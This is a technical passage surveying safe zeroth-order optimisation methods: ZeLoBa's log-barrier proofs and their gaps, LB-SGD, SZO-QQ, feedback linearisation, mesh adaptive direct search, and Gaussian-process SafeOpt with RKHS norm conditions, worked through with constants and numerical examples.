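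Suppose the smoothed margin is between 2Cη and 4Cη. The multiplier η/a is then at least 1/(4C), which equals 2L²/l². The constraint's gradient has length at least l, so the barrier's contribution to g has length at least 2L²/l, which is at least 2L because l cannot exceed L. The objective's gradient has length at most L, and with enough measurements the estimation error is at most L/2. Even if both point straight towards the limit, a net push of at least L/2 away from it remains, so a short enough step does not reduce the smoothed margin. C is small so that this range lies close enough to the limit for the barrier to outweigh the objective and the error combined.

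The words "short enough" hide a gap. The gradient of c_ν can change at a rate of up to √d·L/ν, so a long step could overshoot the region where the push points the right way. The maximum step shrinks as k grows, and the written proof covers the case near the limit only from step

k ≥ (√d·(2 + 1/C))^2.5.

With six parameters and C = 1/8, the proof applies only from about step 2,970, so it covers none of a 500-step run. Starting the counter at 2,970 instead of 1 would make the proof cover every step, but it would limit the first step to 1/49 of the certified radius instead of half.

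The induction also leaves too little room for the smoothing error. The true margin can be up to νL smaller than the smoothed one, and step 4 subtracts another νL. A smoothed margin of 2Cη, which equals 2νL, therefore guarantees only that a is about zero or more, rather than at least νL. If the noise allowance is small, halving ν while keeping the other thresholds would leave enough room, but it would make the gradient estimates noisier.

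Despite both gaps, the engineer can keep every trial safe by measuring at x_k first, computing a and then sampling at a radius no larger than a/L. Every trial then lies inside a certified ball, whatever the values of k, C and l, provided only that L is correct and the noise allowance is valid. Without the induction, however, the engineer has no assurance that the search can continue. If a keeps shrinking, the sampling radius shrinks with it, and the variance due to noise grows as 1/ν².

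The guarantee covers the whole run because the proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among 2K + 1 events. With δ = 0.05 and K = 500, each may fail with a probability of about 0.00005. This strictness requires few extra measurements, since the number of measurements grows only logarithmically with 1/δ and K.

### Corridors and flat spots

The push away from the limit depends on a lower bound l > 0 on the length of the gradient of c_ν. Usmanova and colleagues assume this bound holds wherever the smoothed margin is at most η, but it fails in a narrow corridor.

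Suppose x must stay between −w and w, so that c(x) = |x| − w. The margin is largest at x = 0, where it equals w. The gradient of the smoothed constraint is zero there because c is symmetric about 0. If w is greater than about η, this zero gradient doesn't violate the assumption, because x = 0 lies outside the zone where the assumption applies. If w is smaller, x = 0 lies inside that zone and no positive l satisfies the assumption. With η = 0.1, the assumption holds with l = 1 when w = 0.15 but fails when w = 0.08.

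In a problem with several parameters, the corridor might be a narrow range of controller gains between settings that are too sluggish and settings that oscillate. Usmanova and colleagues give a condition that is easier to check than the assumption itself. At every feasible point, there must be one direction in which all the nearly active constraints increase, so that moving the opposite way decreases them all. No such direction exists in the middle of a narrow corridor, because moving away from one wall means approaching the other.

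The assumption also fails where the constraint has a local peak that comes within η of the limit without crossing it, because the gradient is zero at the top.

Lowering η lets the method handle narrower corridors, but the engineer does not know their width beforehand. The value of l is also hard to determine, because it describes the slope of an unknown function in the region that a cautious engineer has avoided. Choosing a smaller l to be cautious means the safety proof requires many more directions. In the numerical example below, halving l from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the number required by about 90.

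### The convergence theorem and the count of d³/η⁹

Write B_ν for the barrier function of the smoothed problem, f_ν(x) − η log(−c_ν(x)). The theorem states that with enough directions per step and enough steps, the returned iterate satisfies

E‖∇B_ν(x)‖ ≤ 5η.

It also bounds the product of the returned multiplier η/a and the smoothed margin by 3η with high probability, so the output is an approximate KKT point of the smoothed problem. The total number of measurements is of order d³/η⁹, ignoring logarithmic factors.

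| Factor | Origin |
|---|---|
| d² | Variance of the gradient estimates |
| 1/η² | Sampling radius proportional to η, since noise adds variance in proportion to 1/ν² |
| 1/η² | Required accuracy of the gradient, which is of order η |
| d^(5/6) | Extra steps because the smoothed functions can have curvature √d·L/ν |
| 1/η⁵ | Number of steps |

The powers of d multiply to d^(17/6), which the theorem rounds up to d³. Halving η multiplies the count by 512.

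For smooth problems, the earlier algorithm of Usmanova and colleagues needs d³/η⁷ measurements. Both algorithms take about 1/η⁴ measurements per step, so the difference comes entirely from the number of steps, which is 1/η³ for smooth functions and 1/η⁵ for non-smooth ones. The smoothed functions bend more sharply as η and ν shrink, so the algorithm must take shorter steps.

The algorithm returns a random iterate because the proof does not identify a good one. It has already tried the point it returns, so a safe run returns a safe point. In a short run, however, the random choice can be wasteful. On the line example with 500 steps, the algorithm would return its starting point about 12% of the time, because the first step is by far the longest.

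The bound of 5η also needs a correction. The proof assumes that a differs from the smoothed margin only through noise, but step 4 also subtracts νL, and taking more measurements does not remove that difference. On the line, it makes the algorithm settle at a margin of 1.125η, where the slope of B_ν is −1 + 1/1.125, or about −0.11, however small η is. The bound therefore fails once η is below about 0.022, because the magnitude of the slope then exceeds 5η.

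The damage is limited because the gradients in this example balance exactly with the multiplier η/a, which ZeLoBa returns. An engineer who wants B_ν itself to become flat could shrink ν in proportion to η² instead of η, but this would require more measurements.

### What the constants demand

Orders of magnitude leave out the constants, which are large. For safety, the number of directions per step must be at least

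n = 4Σ²(1 + C)²/(C⁴η²),

where Σ = (d + 1)·√(ln(1/δ) + ln(2K + 1))·(√2·σ + Lν). The convergence theorem requires 1/η² times as many when L = 1.

Suppose L = l = 1, η = 0.1, σ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and K = 500. These values are favourable because l equals L, the largest value it can take, and the noise is small. They give a Σ of about 0.59 and the following requirements.

| Purpose | Directions per step |
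|---|---|
| Safety | about 7 × 10⁵ |
| Convergence | about 7 × 10⁷ |

Each direction takes a reading at the sample point and another at the iterate, so the number of trials is twice as high.

The safety figure is so large because the barrier magnifies errors. At the smallest permitted margin, the algorithm multiplies the error in G_c by 1/C = 8. To keep the total error below the barrier's push, the proof requires each gradient estimate to be accurate to about 6% of L. By the variance bound from the previous section, about 27,000 directions would make the typical error that small. The rest of the figure comes from requiring this accuracy at every step with high probability, and from generous rounding in the proof. Even without measurement noise, the formula would give about 157,000 directions, because the directions are chosen at random.

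The required number of steps, K, is even less practical. The theorem sets K to the largest of three expressions, which for these values is (5·ln(1/η)/(Cη))⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁴. At one microsecond per step, that would take more than 20 years.

These conditions are sufficient for the proof, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. No realistic run of ZeLoBa meets them, so the theorem doesn't apply in practice. The certified balls still keep the trials safe, but the evidence that the method makes progress is empirical.

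### The unicycle experiment

Usmanova and colleagues modelled the simulated vehicle that they steered round an obstacle as a unicycle, whose state is a position and a heading. The controller sets the speed and turning rate by multiplying this state by a 3 × 2 matrix, whose entries are the six parameters. The objective is the average squared distance to a goal state.

They used 7 directions per step for 500 steps, which they count as 3,500 measurements, one per direction. They set η = 0.001 and chose L = 40 "by trial". They replaced the theoretical radius Cη/L with the smaller of η/L and a/L, which applies the safeguard described above and avoids the need for l. Over 20 runs from the same safe controller, the controllers improved and no run violated a constraint.

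Twenty clean runs are encouraging but limited evidence. If each run had a 14% chance of a violation, all 20 would still be clean about 5% of the time. The value of L is a greater concern, because setting it by trial is harmless in a simulator but not on a real vehicle.

The paper does not state the noise level, but it must also have been very small. With η = 0.001 and L = 40, the sampling radius is at most 0.000025. With 7 directions, noise of standard deviation 0.0003 would cause a typical gradient error of about 40, as large as the largest gradient that L allows.

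The experiment also does not test the method on a hard non-smooth problem. The only kinks come from merging the constraints, so the functions were smooth along most of the algorithm's path.

Recent work with log barriers also focuses on smooth problems. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train policies from human judgements, mainly for language models. They prove that every policy they run is feasible with high probability, including the perturbed ones used only to estimate gradients. Their constraints apply to a policy's expected score, so a single response from a feasible policy can still be harmful.

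They derive L from the structure of the policy rather than by trial. If the gradient of the log-probability of any action has length at most M_g, then L = M_g/(1 − γ)^(3/2) is valid, where γ is the discount factor. This value is cautious, since γ = 0.99 gives L = 1,000·M_g. In their experiments, the barrier method kept a positive margin throughout training. A primal-dual method, which adjusts the weight on each constraint during training, repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer to the best achievable reward.

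### What the output means for the original problem

The convergence theorem applies to the smoothed functions, but the engineer cares about the original ones. For differentiable functions, Usmanova and colleagues show that the output is also an approximate KKT point of the original problem, with a gradient tolerance of (6 + d)η. For this, they assume that the gradients of the original functions change at a bounded rate, which rules out kinks. For non-smooth functions, they write that they do not yet know how to relate the result to the original problem.

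Goldstein stationarity offers a way to do so. The argument is an inference that combines their theorem with later results. Suppose that at the output x the gradient of B_ν has length at most 5η, and set the multiplier to λ = η/(−c_ν(x)), which is η divided by the smoothed margin. Then

‖∇f_ν(x) + λ∇c_ν(x)‖ ≤ 5η.

Lin and colleagues' result on smoothed gradients implies that ∇f_ν(x) and ∇c_ν(x) are averages of the gradients of f and c, respectively, within distance ν of x. The inequality is therefore the gradient condition for a Goldstein KKT point of the original problem, with radius ν and tolerance 5η.

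The other condition limits the product of the multiplier and the margin. If the smoothed margin is at least 2Cη, as the safety proof requires, it is also at least 2νL. The true margin at x exceeds the smoothed margin by at most νL, which is no more than half the smoothed margin, so the product at x is at most 1.5η.

Grimmer and Jia require such a limit at every point within distance ν of x, not only at x. The margin at a point y exceeds the smoothed margin by at most L times the average distance from y to the points of the ball. That average is at most √2·ν, so the product of the multiplier and the margin is at most (1 + √2/2)η, or about 1.71η. The output is then a Goldstein KKT point with radius ν and tolerances 5η and 1.71η. If the engineer uses the multiplier η/a that ZeLoBa returns, the limit on the product rises to about 3η, provided a is at least νL and the noise allowance is small.

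This conclusion about the merged constraint c carries over to the separate constraints. Wherever the maximum has a gradient, that gradient is the gradient of a constraint that attains the maximum. The average gradient of c therefore splits into shares from individual constraints, and each constraint's multiplier is λ times its share. Since a constraint with a positive share attains the maximum somewhere in the ball, its margin cannot be much larger than that of c, and the product of its multiplier and margin is at most about 2.7η.

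ZeLoBa's radius is at most η/(8L), which is also small enough for the tolerance on the product. With too large a radius, even an exact KKT point can fail the Goldstein test.

No later paper appears to state this connection. Grimmer and Jia do not cite ZeLoBa.

With L = l = 1 and η = 0.1, the radius is 0.0125 and the tolerances are 0.5 and 0.17. A gradient tolerance of 0.5 is weak when no gradient is longer than 1. Reducing η to 0.01 would lower the gradient tolerance to 0.05, if the bound of 5η still held, but would require a billion times as many measurements.

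## Alternatives for smooth constraints or tolerable violations

ZeLoBa assumes only a Lipschitz constant, so it takes short steps and needs very many measurements. Engineers can take longer steps safely if their constraints are smooth, and they have more methods to choose from if they can accept some infeasible trials.

### Longer steps from a smoothness constant

LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent) is the algorithm in Usmanova and colleagues' 2022 paper on log barriers. Like ZeLoBa, it follows an estimated gradient of a log barrier, but it assumes that the objective and all the constraints are M-smooth as well as Lipschitz. It also gives each constraint its own barrier term, because merging the constraints into a maximum would create kinks.

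ZeLoBa moves at most a/(2L), where a is the certified margin. LB-SGD limits the distance to

a/(2|θ| + √(aM)),

where θ is the slope of the constraint along the direction of the step. With several constraints, the smallest limit applies. The formula comes from the quadratic bound, which says that a step of length t raises the constraint by at most |θ|t + Mt²/2. The limit on t keeps this rise below a/2, so at least half the margin remains after every step. Because θ is an estimate, the algorithm adds an allowance for its error.

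Suppose the feasible set is the unit disc, with c(u, v) = u² + v² − 1. On the disc, L = 2 and M = 2. At the point (0.9, 0) the margin is 0.19, so ZeLoBa's rule allows a step of 0.048 in any direction. For a step parallel to the boundary, θ is zero and LB-SGD allows a step of 0.31, which halves the margin to 0.095. For a step straight towards the boundary, θ is 1.8 and LB-SGD allows 0.045, so using smoothness does not permit a longer step in that direction.

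LB-SGD also caps the step length at the norm of the barrier gradient divided by a bound on the barrier's local curvature. This cap prevents overshooting and is needed for convergence, not for safety.

The points sampled to estimate gradients need their own limit. They lie in all directions, so the formula for their radius uses the full length of the constraint's gradient in place of |θ|. But the radius must be chosen before that gradient has been estimated, so a strictly safe implementation has to use L instead, or add M times the distance moved since the previous estimate to the length of that estimate.

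The step rule is unsafe for constraints with kinks, where the quadratic bound can fail.

### What LB-SGD guarantees, and at what cost

With high probability, every trial is feasible, including the samples around each iterate. The number of measurements depends on the type of problem. In the table, ε is the target accuracy, and a strongly convex function curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate.

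| Problem | Steps | Measurements per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | 1/ε³ | d²/ε⁴ | d²/ε⁷ |
| Convex | 1/ε² | d²/ε⁴ | d²/ε⁶ |
| Strongly convex | 1/ε | d²/ε³ | d²/ε⁴ |

For ten parameters and ε = 0.1, the totals are a billion, 100 million and a million, ignoring constants. The 2022 preprint gave d²/ε⁵ for strongly convex problems. In the 2024 journal version, Usmanova and colleagues reduced this to d²/ε⁴ by showing that noisier estimates are good enough.

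With these totals, the result is an approximate KKT point in the non-convex case and a point whose objective value is within ε of the optimum in the other two. LB-SGD also makes better use of its iterates than ZeLoBa, which returns one at random. On non-convex problems, LB-SGD stops once the estimated barrier gradient is small enough and returns the iterate where that estimate was smallest. On convex problems, it returns a weighted average of the iterates, which is safe because the feasible set is convex.

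Convexity also gives a value for l, the lower bound on the constraint's slope near its limit. If a convex constraint starts at −β and rises to −ρ within a distance R, its slope there must be at least (β − ρ)/R. With a starting margin β = 0.5, a feasible set of diameter 1 and ρ = 0.1, the slope is at least 0.4.

The counts hide a heavy dependence on the number of constraints m. The proof guarantees that the margins stay above a multiple of η, the barrier parameter, and that multiple is

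½·(l/(4L(2m + 1)))^m.

Even in the best case, l = L, this quantity is about 0.04 for one constraint, 0.001 for two and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for ten. The required number of measurements grows at least as fast as the fourth power of its inverse. The theorem is therefore useless as it stands for hundreds of constraints, such as one per time step. The soft maximum could help by merging smooth constraints into a single smooth one, though with a larger M.

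### LB-SGD in experiments

Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with two safe methods that fit surrogate models, SafeOpt and LineBO. LineBO searches along one line at a time. The table gives average run times in seconds for a quadratic objective with linear constraints. The algorithms were not given the information that the constraints were linear.

| Parameters | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
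| SafeOpt | 4.3 | 114 | 213 |
| LineBO | 8.2 | 18 | 41 |
| LB-SGD | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The SafeOpt figures for three and four parameters come from a faster heuristic version. With four parameters, LB-SGD also needed fewer measurements than SafeOpt or LineBO. On a second, non-convex problem of the same size, LB-SGD did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO.

On a problem with 20 parameters, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds and LineBO took 1,038 seconds. The solution lay on the boundary of the safe region, where LineBO can get stuck because few of the lines it might pick lead to a point that is both safe and better. When the researchers loosened the constraint so that the solution lay in the interior, LineBO worked well again.

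These runs used far fewer measurements than the theorem requires. In the quadratic test, LB-SGD took about d/2 measurements per step, with noise of standard deviation 0.001. Relying on so few measurements on noisy hardware would be risky, because the estimate divides by a measured margin and the researchers call the method very sensitive to noise.

The largest experiment used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot steers towards a goal around obstacles, guided by camera images. The policy had about 588,400 parameters. The researchers first trained it on an easier task with a larger goal area to get a safe starting point, then switched to a smaller goal. They tested three robots with five random seeds each.

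After the switch to the harder task, LB-SGD kept within the constraint on all three robots. An augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty weight as it learns, quickly violated the constraint because it had to learn a new weight, but it ended with slightly better task performance. Constrained policy optimisation violated the constraint on every robot and task, even after at least 10 million training steps.

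This result is evidence about log barriers more than about black-box optimisation. The gradients came from a learned model of the environment, so they were biased, and the safety theorem did not apply. The constraint also limited only the expected total cost of an episode, so a single episode could exceed the limit. Usmanova and colleagues write that their condition on the constraint's slope holds automatically when there is only one constraint, but a single constraint with a flat spot near its limit would violate that condition.

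### Optimising over a local safe set

LB-SGD chooses a step direction, then uses a smoothness constant to limit the step's length. *Safe Zeroth-Order Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents SZO-QQ, which uses the constant to construct a region of safe points and then picks the best point in it. SZO-QQ assumes exact measurements.

At each iterate x, the algorithm computes r = margin/L, the radius of the certified ball. It estimates every constraint's gradient G from d further measurements, one along each coordinate axis, at a distance of at most r/√d. The local safe set contains every step s that satisfies

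c(x) + G·s + 2M‖s‖² ≤ 0

for each constraint.

This condition has 2M where the quadratic bound has M/2. The larger coefficient allows for the error in G, which has length at most Mr/2 and so changes the predicted value by at most Mr‖s‖/2. If the step is longer than r, this change is less than M‖s‖²/2, which the larger coefficient more than covers. If the step is no longer than r, the Lipschitz bound already makes it safe.

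The condition for each constraint describes a ball, so the safe set is an intersection of balls. The algorithm minimises the objective plus a small penalty on step length over this set, which is a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly. If the objective is unknown, the algorithm adds a variable γ and minimises it subject to f(x) − γ ≤ 0, which turns the objective into one more constraint.

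The table compares the longest steps that each safety rule allows from the point (0.9, 0) of the disc, assuming exact gradients.

| Direction | ZeLoBa | LB-SGD | SZO-QQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the boundary | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Parallel to the boundary | 0.048 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Away from the boundary | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.54 |

LB-SGD's formula contains |θ|, so it limits steps away from a constraint boundary as tightly as steps toward it. SZO-QQ does not make this simplification, and it may use up nearly all the margin in one step.

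Guo and colleagues prove that every trial is feasible and that the objective never increases between iterates. The algorithm returns an η-KKT pair (an approximate KKT point with its multipliers) after at most order d/η² iterations and d²/η² measurements. These bounds hold if the iterates approach a strict local minimum, the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent there, and η is small enough. With m similar constraints, the iteration bound grows like m², much more slowly than the exponential bound in LB-SGD's proof.

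For ten parameters and η = 0.1, d²/η² is 10,000, against a billion for LB-SGD. Most of the gap comes from measurement noise, although Guo and colleagues present their count as an improvement on LB-SGD's. Usmanova and colleagues showed in their earlier work on smooth log barriers that a barrier method with exact values needs about d/η³ measurements, also 10,000 here, for a slightly weaker KKT condition.

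In tests without noise, SZO-QQ used fewer measurements than LB-SGD. On a problem with two parameters, it made 21 measurements in the first 1.5 seconds, while LB-SGD made 32,546. LB-SGD was ahead at that point but slowed near the boundary, and SZO-QQ overtook it. On a simulated power network with 11 parameters and 142 constraints, SZO-QQ reached a cost of 810 after about 3,200 measurements, while LB-SGD needed more than 5,300. A version of SafeOpt reached 823 after about 100 measurements but then stopped improving, so Guo and colleagues suggest using it to find a starting point for SZO-QQ.

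For the two-parameter test, they chose L and M by trial and error. For an engineer who does not know the constants, they suggest starting with a guess and increasing it after each infeasible trial. When they started from L = M = 0.2 and doubled, the run had two infeasible trials and no more after that. An engineer who did this on hardware would lose the guarantee.

### Steering the constraint values back

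The 2025 paper *Zeroth-Order Constrained Optimization from a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization* treats the constraint values as a system's output and the multipliers as its controls. At each step, its algorithm, ZOFL, chooses multipliers so that the predicted change in each constraint h is at most −ηKh, where η here is the step size and K is a positive gain. With ηK = 0.1, a violation of 0.2 should shrink to 0.18 or less, and a safety margin of 0.2 should stay at 0.18 or more.

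Estimated gradients alone are not enough to make this prediction reliable, because their errors stop the terms from cancelling as intended. ZOFL therefore takes extra measurements of how the constraints change along the few directions in which it might move.

For inequality constraints, the guarantee limits the size of violations. With high probability, the violation at step t is at most

(1 − ηK)^t·V + (C₂ρ² + C₁η)/K,

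where V is the violation at the start, ρ is the distance of the extra measurements, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A feasible start makes V zero, but the other terms remain, so iterates can still cross the limit. The bound also says nothing about the measurements around the iterates. If an iterate sits exactly on the limit, a pair of measurements on opposite sides of it will usually include an infeasible one.

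An engineer could tighten the constraints by the size of the bound, but the constants are large. With ten parameters and every other constant in the formula set to 1, C₁ is 7,050, so holding that term below 0.01 requires a step size of about 0.0000014. (The proof appears to drop a square that would make the step size smaller still.)

The theory also assumes that the constraints have three derivatives and that their gradients are linearly independent everywhere, and it does not cover substantial measurement noise. The proof that ZOFL comes close to a KKT point applies only to equality constraints. In simulations, including a heating-control problem, ZOFL violated constraints less than competing methods at a similar cost. It suits constraints where a small violation does little harm, such as thermal comfort limits.

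### Mesh adaptive direct search

If infeasible trials are acceptable and the functions have kinks, direct search can be used without gradients or a Lipschitz constant. The basic method, called polling, measures the objective at a few points around the best one so far. If one of them is better, the search moves there. Otherwise it shortens the polling distance and polls again.

Polling along fixed directions can fail at a kink. Take

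f(u, v) = 3|u − v| + |u + v|,

which has its minimum at the origin. At (1, 1) the value is 2, and a step of any length along either axis raises it. Only directions within about 18° of the diagonal towards the origin lower the value, so a search that polls along the axes stays at (1, 1) for ever.

Charles Audet and John Dennis introduced mesh adaptive direct search (MADS) in 2006 to avoid this. All its trials lie on a grid, or mesh, whose spacing shrinks faster than the polling distance. In two dimensions, with a polling distance of 1 and a spacing of 1, the square around the current point has 8 grid points on it. With a distance of 1/4 and a spacing of 1/16, it has 32. Each poll uses only a few of these points, but over the whole run the polling directions come arbitrarily close to every direction. At (1, 1) the search therefore eventually finds a downhill direction.

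MADS can handle constraints in two ways. The extreme barrier treats the objective as infinite at any infeasible point, so the search never moves there. It needs a feasible starting point, but the only constraint information it uses from each trial is whether the point was feasible, so it works even when a failed run returns no measurements. The progressive barrier adds up the squared violations and accepts infeasible points whose total is below a threshold that falls as the search goes on. It can start from an infeasible point and approach the solution from outside the feasible set.

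The convergence theory covers non-smooth functions. Suppose the trials stay in a bounded region and polls fail on ever finer meshes at points that converge to a limit. If the objective is Lipschitz near that limit, the limit is Clarke stationary in the unconstrained case. With constraints, no direction leading from the limit into the feasible set has a negative Clarke derivative, a conservative version of the slope that allows for kinks. The theory does not give the number of measurements needed, which is consistent with the impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues, and its standard version assumes exact values. The feedback-linearisation paper adds that related pattern-search methods are hard to extend to many parameters.

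Despite its name, the extreme barrier does not make trials safe. A log barrier uses the measured margin to turn the search back before it reaches the limit, whereas the extreme barrier takes effect only after a trial has violated the limit. The car would have to leave the track before the setting was recorded as bad. An engineer who knows L could keep the trials safe by skipping any polling point outside the certified ball, but the convergence theory would then no longer cover solutions on the boundary, because the search might skip directions it needs.

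### The methods compared

The table lists each method's guarantees as its theorems state them. "Fresh noise" is one-point feedback.

| Method | Functions | Feedback | Trials | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeLoBa | Lipschitz | Fresh noise | All safe with high probability | d³/η⁹ |
| LB-SGD | Lipschitz and smooth | Fresh noise | All safe with high probability | d²/η⁷ |
| SZO-QQ | Lipschitz and smooth | Exact values | All safe | d²/η² |
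| ZOFL | Constraints with three derivatives | Nearly exact values | Violations at iterates bounded | No rate |
| MADS | Lipschitz near the solution | Exact values | Any may be unsafe | No rate |

Only ZeLoBa handles kinked constraints while keeping trials safe. For smooth constraints, LB-SGD is the better choice when measurements are noisy, and SZO-QQ is better when noise is negligible and measurements are expensive.

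### Does non-smoothness have an unavoidable price?

ZeLoBa's count and that of the earlier smooth method are both upper bounds, and a better algorithm or proof could lower either. The factor of 1/η² between them therefore does not establish how much harder non-smoothness makes the problem.

When measurements are exact, non-smooth objectives need more of them than smooth ones, at least for problems with very many parameters. Kornowski's lower bound of 1/(rη³) becomes 1/η⁴ when the Goldstein radius r equals η, compared with about 1/η² for smooth functions. An unconstrained problem is a safe problem whose limits never matter, so safe algorithms of the kind his bound covers also need this many measurements.

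In the unconstrained theory, noise removes the gap between the smooth and non-smooth counts. With two-point feedback, the smooth count is d/η⁴ and the best non-smooth count is d/(rη³), so the two are equal when r = η.

ZeLoBa addresses the remaining case, in which the constraints are unknown and the noise is fresh. The factor of 1/η² seems avoidable here, although this is an inference from Usmanova and colleagues' theorem on LB-SGD. Their bound on the number of steps depends on M only through the product Mη. A smoothed function has M = √d·L/ν, so if the smoothing radius ν is proportional to η, Mη stays the same size as η shrinks. The reason is that a log barrier already has curvature of order 1/η near the limit, even for smooth constraints, and smoothing a kink only adds curvature of the same order.

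Running LB-SGD on the smoothed objective and a single smoothed constraint would then take about √d/η³ steps. Each step would still need about d²/η⁴ measurements, which gives a total of

d^(5/2)/η⁷.

The algorithm would have to estimate the smoothed margin by averaging readings from random points inside the ball, because the value at the centre can differ from it by up to νL. It would also have to keep ν to at most half the smoothed margin divided by L, so that every sample is safe. A full proof would have to check that the sphere estimator meets the noise conditions. If it does, kinks multiply LB-SGD's count by √d, or about 3 for ten parameters, whereas ZeLoBa's count is 1,000 times LB-SGD's at η = 0.1.

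Proving that some loss of efficiency is unavoidable in this case would require a lower bound for optimisation under unknown constraints. Usmanova and colleagues knew of no such bound in 2024.

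## Using a surrogate model to certify safe points

ZeLoBa uses each batch of measurements for a single step and then discards it. A surrogate model keeps every measurement and uses them all to predict the functions at untried points. This saves trials, but the predictions are reliable only if the model's assumptions hold, and kinks violate the usual ones.

### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process (GP) starts from a kernel k(x, y), which says how closely the function values at two points are expected to agree. The squared-exponential kernel, a common choice, is exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2ℓ²)), where the length-scale ℓ sets how far the agreement extends. After t trials with readings y_t, the model predicts a mean and a variance at every point x:

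μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + vI)⁻¹y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + vI)⁻¹k_t(x).

Here k_t(x) lists the kernel values between x and the points tried, K_t holds the kernel values between those points, and v is the noise variance that the model assumes. (In this section σ_t(x) is the model's uncertainty, and σ alone is still the noise level.)

Suppose a single trial gives a constraint reading of −0.5, with v = 0.01. At the tested point, the model predicts −0.495 with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a point where the kernel value is 0.9, it predicts −0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.45. Far away, it predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1, as it did before the trial.

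To certify safety, the engineer needs bounds that hold at every point and after every trial. The theory supplies them in the form

|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x) for all x and t, with probability at least 1 − δ,

and the same form applies to each constraint. Among the values of β_t that Fiedler and colleagues review, the most widely used in the analysis of safe methods is

β_t = B + σ√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

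It requires an assumed noise variance v of at least 1. Here γ_t is the most information that t measurements could provide about the function under the model, and B is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm.

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel k consists of sums of kernel bumps, f = Σ α_j k(·, x_j), and the limits of such sums. Each sum has squared norm ΣΣ α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j), so a single bump of height 3 has norm 3. Like L for a Lipschitz function, the norm limits how much the function can vary between measurements. With exact readings, a function of norm at most B differs from the model's mean by at most Bσ_t(x). The other term in β_t allows for noise. It is about 0.46 when σ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and γ = 5, so a norm bound of 10 gives a β of about 10.5.

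Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that this holds even if an adversary chooses the function, provided its norm is at most B.

### SafeOpt step by step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt and tested it on film recommendations and on spinal cord stimulation for patients with spinal injuries. This version uses one function as both the objective and the safety measure. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to handle separate constraints in SafeOpt-MC. With one constraint c and a finite grid of candidate points, each round runs as follows.

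1. Compute upper and lower confidence bounds for f and c at every grid point, and keep the tightest bounds found so far.
2. Enlarge the safe set. A grid point x′ joins if some point x already in the set has an upper bound on c(x) that, increased by L‖x − x′‖, is still at most zero.
3. Find the possible optima. These are the safe points whose lower bound on f is no higher than the smallest upper bound on f in the safe set. (The papers maximise and call them maximisers.)
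4. Find the expanders. A safe point is an expander if a reading equal to its lower bound on c would certify at least one new grid point.
5. Among the possible optima and the expanders, try the point with the widest confidence interval, and update the model.

In the example above, β = 2 gives an upper bound on c of −0.495 + 0.199, or about −0.30, at the point tried. With L = 10, SafeOpt then certifies a radius of 0.03 around that point. Many implementations fix β at a value such as 2, but no theorem supports this choice, and it can lead to constraint violations.

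Some popular variants omit L and certify any point where the GP's upper bound is at most zero. In the example, a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 0.2 gives a radius of about 0.045, and the increase over the radius obtained with L comes entirely from the kernel.

SafeOpt explores widely at first because of step 5. For most kernels the uncertainty is greatest at the edge of the safe set, so early trials push the edge outwards. Once the readings there come close to the limit, the algorithm divides its trials between the edge and the likely optima.

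### What the theorem promises

Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best point that a safe method could reach from the starting set. Suppose the optimiser could learn c to within ε at every point known to be safe. It could begin with the starting set, add every point that can then be certified using L, learn c at the new points, and repeat until there were no more points to add. The result is called the reachable set. Only methods with a further safeguard, such as GoSafe with its backup controller, can search outside this set.

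The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and after t* trials SafeOpt can name a point within ε of the best in the reachable set. In the notation used here, t* is the smallest number with

t*/(β²γ) ≥ C₁(N + 1)/ε²,

where β and γ take their values at t*, N is the number of grid points reachable with perfect knowledge of c, and C₁ is about 11.5 when v = 1. For N = 1,000, ε = 0.1, β = 10.5 and γ = 5, the bound is more than 600 million trials, and γ would in fact have grown by then. Like ZeLoBa's count, it is a worst-case figure that no real run approaches. Unlike ZeLoBa's, it is proportional to the number of grid points, which for a fixed spacing grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

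### What a kink does to the proof

The theorem needs a finite B. For kernels that depend only on x − y, the squared RKHS norm is a weighted integral of the function's Fourier transform,

‖f‖² = ∫ |f̂(ω)|²/k̂(ω) dω,

up to a constant. Fiedler and colleagues take this description from Holger Wendland's textbook *Scattered Data Approximation* (2004). The norm is finite only if the function contains little enough of the high frequencies that the kernel itself lacks.

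Every function in the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel has derivatives of all orders, so a function with a kink lies outside it. The squared RKHS norm is, up to a constant, the integral of |f̂(ω)|²/k̂(ω), where f̂ and k̂ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. If f is |x|, cut off smoothly far from zero, f̂ shrinks only like 1/ω², while k̂ shrinks like exp(−ℓ²ω²/2). The integrand therefore grows without limit, and the norm is infinite.

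Matérn kernels are rougher. They have a parameter s > 0, usually 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2, and their transform in d dimensions is proportional to

(2s/ℓ² + ‖ω‖²)^(−(s + d/2)).

Dividing by the kernel's spectral density weights |f̂(ω)|² by roughly ‖ω‖^(2s + d) at high frequencies. The functions for which the integral of this weighted quantity is finite form the Sobolev space of order s + d/2, which means they have s + d/2 square-integrable derivatives, a number that may be fractional.

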